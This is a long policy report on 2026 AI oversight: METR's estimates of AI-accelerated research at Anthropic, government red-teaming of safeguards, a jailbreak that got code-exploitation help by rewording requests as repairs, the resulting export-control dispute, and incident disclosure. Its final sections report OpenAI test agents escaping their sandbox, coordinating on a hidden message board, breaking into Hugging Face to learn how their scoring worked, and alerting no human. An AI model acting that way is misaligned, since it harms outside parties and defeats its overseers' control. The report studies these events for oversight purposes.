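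The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of a doubling. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by October may therefore depend on how much of the increase it attributes to AI. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thought, from reading the report and the policy, that the company had already crossed it.

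Other estimates of the effect differ even more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for computers to run it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

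Randomised trials could settle some of this, but they have become harder to run. METR has paid software developers to do tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) found that wider use of AI made AI's effect on individual tasks harder to measure. People who now rely on AI for most of their work may be unwilling to do a long task without it.

Readers can't check the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going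 faster.

METR's access also showed how much a public document can leave out. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, described a higher true figure as plausible, and included one indicator of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

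A similar problem had appeared in Anthropic's February risk report, which METR (2026) also reviewed. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

### What officials receive

The American framework for advanced models gives officials no clear way to get information about autonomy or AI doing AI research, because Executive Order 14409's threshold covers only cyber capability. CAISI's agreements with five companies may go further, but they are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover automation or models that companies use only internally.

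Testing before release also comes late for this risk, because a model can start helping with research on the day its developer's staff get it. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October, and these accounted for much of the speed-up METR described. The order sets the period for government access by counting back from a model's release to trusted partners, but that release never happens if a company uses the model only for its own research.

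California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply without stating how much AI had sped up its research. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't see what the state has learned.

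The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more of the relevant abilities. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to consider whether their most advanced models can work autonomously, replicate themselves or automate AI research. They report to the EU's AI Office on each such model by the time they put it on the European market. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps purely for its own research.

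American officials received Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold because of a different law. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had to disclose important risks to investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission protects investors and has no programme for testing AI models. A company without such plans to sell shares would not have had to file anything.

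There is no public sign that any government has read METR's uncut report, which ran to about 100 pages. Thezvi urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for it.

### Whether the measures are good enough to use

In a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", AI company staff asked for government-backed tools to pace automated AI development. Anthropic had called in June for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause work on frontier models. Any such tool needs to measure how fast the work is going in a way that outsiders can check.

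Without that, a promise to slow down is hard to assess. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research would be exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and that nobody outside the company can check whether it follows the rule. Amodei also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, which would raise the same problems at companies that may be less willing to comply.

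This is arguably the largest gap in cooperation between governments and companies. AISI has run its own cybersecurity tests on several companies' models and published the results, including some that surprised it, but no government has published a comparable estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If the pace has doubled, a test programme designed around yearly progress now has about six months to do the same job. McCandlish wrote that it is difficult for policymakers to get "a strong sense" of the rate from outside.

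The opposing argument is that the measures are too immature to carry much legal weight. METR had excellent access and still could not narrow its estimate beyond a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic met its own threshold partly because of what it expects from models that don't exist yet. If a law took effect at a speed-up of two, companies would have an incentive to choose a calculation that gave a figure just below that, such as 1.9. The law would also be unfair to a company whose earlier progress happened to be slow.

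These objections make a convincing case against a legal limit on the speed-up, but not against telling officials more. A government can ask when a company's staff began using a new model, how much computing power the company's agents use, or what the blocked decisions were, even without an agreed formula. McCandlish's worry about a road map applies mainly to publication. Anthropic already lets government testers use some of its unreleased models, which are at least as sensitive as a description of its research. But it has reason to worry about leaks, and its relations with the administration have been poor.

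Even CAISI could afford to run a study like METR's at all five companies it has agreements with. METR's study took about 28 weeks of one person's work, plus a good deal of Anthropic's time, so five would take about 140 weeks of work, or three people for a year. CAISI might struggle, though, to hire people who can interpret the data. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could do some of the work if the companies let them tell officials what they can't publish.

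## Faults in safeguards, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of faults that British and American government testers had found in their safeguards and how the companies had fixed most of them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order in response to a fault in a newer Anthropic safeguard, and Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide.

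### The repairs of 2025

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the version that OpenAI released to customers. It found two traditional software vulnerabilities, which its staff at first thought useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. OpenAI reported that the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker might have used it to control the computer systems the agent could access during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

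UK AISI's work with OpenAI, which ran from May to August 2025, was slower and broader. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of those safeguards, let it read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. In response to the findings, OpenAI changed the product itself and how it enforced its policies. It also gave more training to some of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check for harmful requests and answers, and corrected settings that AISI found were letting harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI did not state how long any of these fixes took.

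Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's Constitutional Classifiers, its filters for catching jailbreaks. Government testers got past early versions with false annotations, disguised requests and harmful text split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks. The testers also built an automated system for improving attacks, and had recently used it to produce another universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that it was using this second jailbreak to improve its safeguards, so it had apparently not finished the repair when it published. It did not say how long any of the repairs took.

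Anthropic showed the testers the classifiers' scores, which criminals would not have, so they could see which changes brought an attack closer to success. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for an outsider to find. A long list of faults may therefore reflect good access as much as weak safeguards. By OpenAI's account, AISI thought the protections had become much stronger by the end of the summer. Developing a universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before the attack was ready.

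The agencies have confirmed less than the companies reported. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) briefly confirms that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security issues and that improvements followed, and it refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is just as brief, but confirms that both companies gave the institute tools and details of safeguards that are not public. Neither agency repeated the 50% success rate or the one-day repair. They probably would not have recommended posts they thought badly wrong, but the evidence for the speed and completeness of the repairs still comes only from the companies.

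Press coverage is also a weak check. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless, but OpenAI had attributed that judgement to CAISI.

In the weeks before Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. No tester found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not break the hours down by tester or list any faults it repaired before the launch, so this account is less useful than the one from 2025.

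### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic also had a dispute with the Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company barred customers from using it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that on 27 February the administration barred federal contractors from using Anthropic's products, and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The label is for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems, and officials had never applied it to an American business before.

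The courts have split over the supply-chain risk designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation under one law was "illegal and baseless" and that officials had made it to retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the restrictions as still in force. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling.

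Both designations arose from a dispute over what Anthropic would let the department do with its models, not from a government test of what a model could do. But Lin also found that the department had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, and that the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had let it respond first. Anthropic made much the same complaint about the June order.

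### The launch and Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an unnamed source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and nobody had objected. According to unnamed sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear that they would treat the release as the first test of Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier.

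Some officials were already unhappy before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the NSA was by then pushing for emergency export controls. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. If the Post's report is right, the fault in Fable 5 gave some officials a reason to impose controls they already wanted.

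Researchers at Amazon found the fault within days of the launch. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested that he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

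Anthropic has publicly confirmed that the report came from Amazon. The story of the phone calls comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, and Amazon's spokesperson would not discuss it. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Asked about Jassy at a House hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny the report but testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

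### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time. By about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

The government and Anthropic disagree about most of what happened earlier that day. David Sacks gave the government's account on the record, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside Anthropic's. Much of the other reporting relies on unnamed sources.

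| Point in dispute | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 (unnamed official, Axios) | The government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details (unnamed source, Axios) |
| Anthropic's response | Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Sacks, on the record) | Anthropic never refused to fix anything (unnamed source, Fox Business) |
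| Reaching the chief executive | Anthropic said Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach (unnamed official, Fox Business) | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (unnamed source, Fox Business) |
| Seriousness | The bypass gave users a working "cyber weapon" (Sacks, on the record) | The bypass exposed minor flaws that other public models can also find (Anthropic, on the record) |

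Some of these accounts could be true at the same time. Anthropic might have offered to work on a fix but refused to take Fable 5 offline in the meantime, and an official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could fairly have called that a refusal. Both sides agree that the government first made an informal request and used its legal powers when it didn't get what it wanted.

### How an export rule reached a chatbot

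Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS can do this immediately, without publishing a proposed rule and asking for comments. Kessler told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences.

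The order depends on three legal steps. Commerce first had to treat the models as technology subject to export controls. It then had to treat a foreign national's use of a model as a "release" of that technology. Finally, it had to apply the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. That rule is old and lawyers accept it, but many doubt the first two steps.

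Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both steps novel. Companies have taken BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such remote access under export controls, which suggests that members did not think existing law covered it. The order also cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

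Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why using a model may not count as release. A customer sees the model's answers but never its parameters or code. The government could reply that rivals can train their own model on many of those answers, a method called distillation. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of ordinary software that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

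Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and he thought this could arguably cover some of a model's answers, such as ones that help with a cyberattack. That reading would support a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on all foreign use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

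On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether freely available models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Full public answers would settle most of the factual dispute. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

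### How serious the fault was

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her findings. The researchers had given Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security problems but produced patches when they worded the request as an ordinary repair job. They then did some work by hand to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. The model had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for flaws in someone else's software.

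Moussouris thought this was how the model should behave, because defenders need to make exactly such requests. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. The signers acknowledged that Anthropic's new models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but said the models were "not uniquely good" at it.

On 30 June Anthropic published results that support this view. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

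The company also argued that the bypass had unlocked only requests within what it calls the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers deliberately block. This margin means that a jailbreak can get some blocked requests through without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic had made it unusually wide for Fable 5.

These arguments are strong on what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, but weaker on what someone else might have got. The researchers used flaws that were already known. If a weaker model can find the same flaws, the test was too easy to show whether the bypass also gave access to Fable 5's more advanced skills. Testing this would require harder code with undiscovered flaws, and a comparison between Fable 5 with the bypass and Mythos 5 without the safeguards. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but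 it did not publish such a comparison.

Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On 12 June it described a demonstration that had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, but it did not mention until 30 June that the model had written exploit code. The omission may have been innocent, because the company responded within hours and had received only spoken evidence from the government. But it would not have reassured an official who had read Amazon's report.

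The government has published no technical case of its own. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats to national security because they did not reach the level of Mythos. This helps explain why Anthropic's comparisons persuaded no one in Washington that weekend. Anthropic was arguing that the fault in the safeguards was small, while officials were worried about how capable the model behind them was.

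Politics may have played a part too. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's decision to have Moussouris review the findings might have made things worse, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. These details make it harder to believe that officials would have treated the same fault in a friendlier company's model the same way, though they don't show that Lutnick acted in bad faith.

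### From 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security researchers think no company can currently build.

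Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it.

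Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate, and "releases" could mean anything from telling officials the launch date to asking their permission. He made no lasting commitment in return, reserving the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time.

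The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that any meaningful fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and she was right at least that it would become less useful. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days.

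CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. This account comes from the company whose safeguards were tested rather than from CAISI. The reported finding also casts some doubt on the government's order, because faults in the old safeguards had supposedly justified it.

Anthropic published more detailed commitments of its own on the day the controls ended:

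- It will give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and let them test the new safeguards.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
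- It will work with officials and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The offer of computing power could substantially help an agency as poorly funded as CAISI. But Anthropic did not say how many days of early access it would give, how quickly it would report a jailbreak, or what it would do if the testers asked it to postpone a launch.

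### Why the two faults led to such different results

Based on the published facts, CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was at least as alarming as Amazon's work on Fable 5. It succeeded about half the time against a product already in use, and it could have let an attacker impersonate users. OpenAI fixed the flaw in a day, and the public learned of it roughly two months later. There is no sign that anyone in government asked OpenAI to take the product down.

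The faults themselves explain part of the difference. OpenAI could fix a flaw in its software without removing anything useful to customers. Anthropic had to make its model worse at repairing code, a legitimate task, because a repair request looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or someone who stole it. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent also endangered its own users, while a model that finds vulnerabilities for criminals could endanger people who have never used it.

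The two cases also differed in who handled the report. In 2025 CAISI's technical staff took their finding directly to the company's engineers, and both could check it. In 2026 Amazon's finding reached the treasury secretary by telephone, and within about a day the commerce secretary had issued an order without a review by other agencies. Anthropic already knew about the fault from Amazon. If the report had gone through CAISI, someone could have run the same test on a few other models before anyone called the treasury secretary. Anthropic ran roughly that comparison afterwards.

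Nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a company should withdraw a model. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find out about it. Such a scale would have helped in June but wouldn't have settled the argument. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, but it would score high on the last because it was simple and newspapers soon reported it. Officials and companies could still disagree about which criterion matters more.

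### What "voluntary" meant in June

Anthropic had cooperated in most of the ways a company could, letting the government test Fable 5's safeguards and reportedly announcing the launch date in advance. It then declined an informal request to take the model down, and a compulsory order followed within hours. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* contrasted the order with the voluntary system the White House had chosen ten days earlier.

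Officials have since described the relationship as if it were closer to licensing than to partnership. Lutnick wrote, when he announced the end of the controls, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path.

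On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. The models were evidently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, since *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a government preview before their wider release in July. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. This is a clear case of a company changing a release because the government asked, but the public doesn't know whether a test result prompted the request.

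Companies can still choose whether to sign an agreement with CAISI or hand over a particular model. Since the June order against Anthropic, however, a company that refuses a specific request from the White House has to consider that it could receive a similar order. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so under a law with a fair and transparent process.

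The threat may get officials more access, but it could also make companies less frank. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. It and every other developer now know that a report of one can take a product off the market for weeks, which gives them good reason to define "significant" narrowly. Outside researchers face a similar problem, because reporting a fault in good faith could leave thousands of defenders without a tool they rely on.

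### Whether CAISI's access helped

CAISI's agreement with Anthropic did not prevent the dispute. Before the launch, Anthropic's main reassurance was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but Amazon's technique was narrow. The testers may have missed it, or seen something like it and thought it unimportant. Officials also had no rule for deciding which faults should stop a launch, and even a perfect test would not have given them one.

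It is also unclear what part CAISI played in the decision. When a congresswoman pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing risks was CAISI's job. If CAISI assessed Fable 5 before the order, its judgement is hard to reconcile with the praise that Anthropic later reported, though the two could be consistent if CAISI thought the safeguards were excellent but the underlying model was still too dangerous to release. If CAISI made no assessment, Lutnick issued the order without the technical advice that the government had spent almost two years arranging.

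The access was more useful afterwards. CAISI's researchers already knew Anthropic's staff and systems, and could compare the new classifier with the old one in less than three weeks. The comparison gave Lutnick some grounds for reversing himself besides the company's assurances. How much weight he gave their tests is unknown. Neither he nor CAISI has published them, and the talks also covered matters that testing could not settle, such as how Anthropic would handle its next release.

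## Incidents in 2025 and 2026: who was told, and when

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model being tested gained access to non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. By contrast, the American treasury secretary heard about the fault in Fable 5, which is not known to have harmed anyone, two days after the model's launch.

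Real incidents, unlike agreements and test scores, can show whether a warning reaches the people who need it, if the dates are public. In the table, "unknown" means that the statements and press reports discussed below don't give the date.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | 2025, start unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | Within about ten days | 13 November 2025 |
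| Medicare website (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | Late September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19–20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July, but it already knew of the attack | By 16 July (from Hugging Face); unknown (from OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April 2026 or later | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
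| An outside firm (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 8 August |
| Three companies (Google) | Summer 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 October |
| Test runs on the live internet (UK AISI) | 25–28 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | AISI is part of the government | After 28 July, day unknown |
| Attacks on Canadian, EU and British bodies | Late 2026, days unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By early December |

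### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic reported on 13 November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people made a handful of important decisions.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September. Over about the next ten days, it closed the attackers' accounts, told affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic discovered it. Telling victims before the public is sensible because victims need to change their passwords at once, and early publicity can help the intruder. All of these dates come from Anthropic, which named neither the victims nor the agencies, so outsiders can't ask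 them when they were told.

In that case, people outside the company gave the orders. In most of the 2026 incidents, the attacker was a model that a company was testing, so the company had to recognise its own mistake and report it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, on agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol and a model kept for internal research. The company's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found that they copied four private code repositories.

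Hugging Face's own staff caught the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the investigators switched to GLM-5.2, one of the Chinese open-weight models that UK AISI had tested.

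OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity inside its systems. A day later, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own inquiry. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

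Once OpenAI understood what had happened, then, it took about a day to publish. Understanding it took much longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs or failed to act on them. The technical report describes three:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
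- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared software service, investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then restarted cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

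On 6 July, one day after opening the investigation, OpenAI reported a flaw in the compromised software to its maker, JFrog. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws to each other, and it worked, but no such routine existed for reporting that agents were escaping from a test. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July response did not realize that agents meant to work separately had been communicating.

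### What the American government heard

It is much less clear when the government was told. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had been notified. This fits the published dates, since Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July and OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July.

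Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. In Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and an unnamed source said it had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. The article gives no date and names no agency, so it is unclear whether or when OpenAI told CAISI, its main contact for testing.

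On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing and complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that, in its reply to his questions, OpenAI had not named any agency it had shared information with. Naming the agencies and the dates would not have revealed anything useful to a hacker.

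OpenAI may not have broken any rule by leaving this vague. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that officials had tried not to make Executive Order 14409 regulatory, CyberScoop reported.

Testing before release might not have helped either. OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", then clarified on 28 July that it had never intended to release the model. Testing tied to upcoming releases can miss such a model, and this one harmed an outside business.

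Government tests had shown what models like GPT-5.6 Sol could do. OpenAI pointed to UK AISI's work on long simulated attacks and wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face had a security team, but it caught the agents only after they had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems.

### What METR could check

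OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but gave reasons for joining it. Casar, citing the published reports, says that none of the agents alerted a human.

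OpenAI had said publicly in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but the investigators found that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden text that counted as a solution, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. Locking away the solutions would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

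OpenAI's August account gives another reason for the agents' persistence. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some may have no solution. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, might prevent some escapes even without stronger containment.

Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them more complete records. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they described the agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

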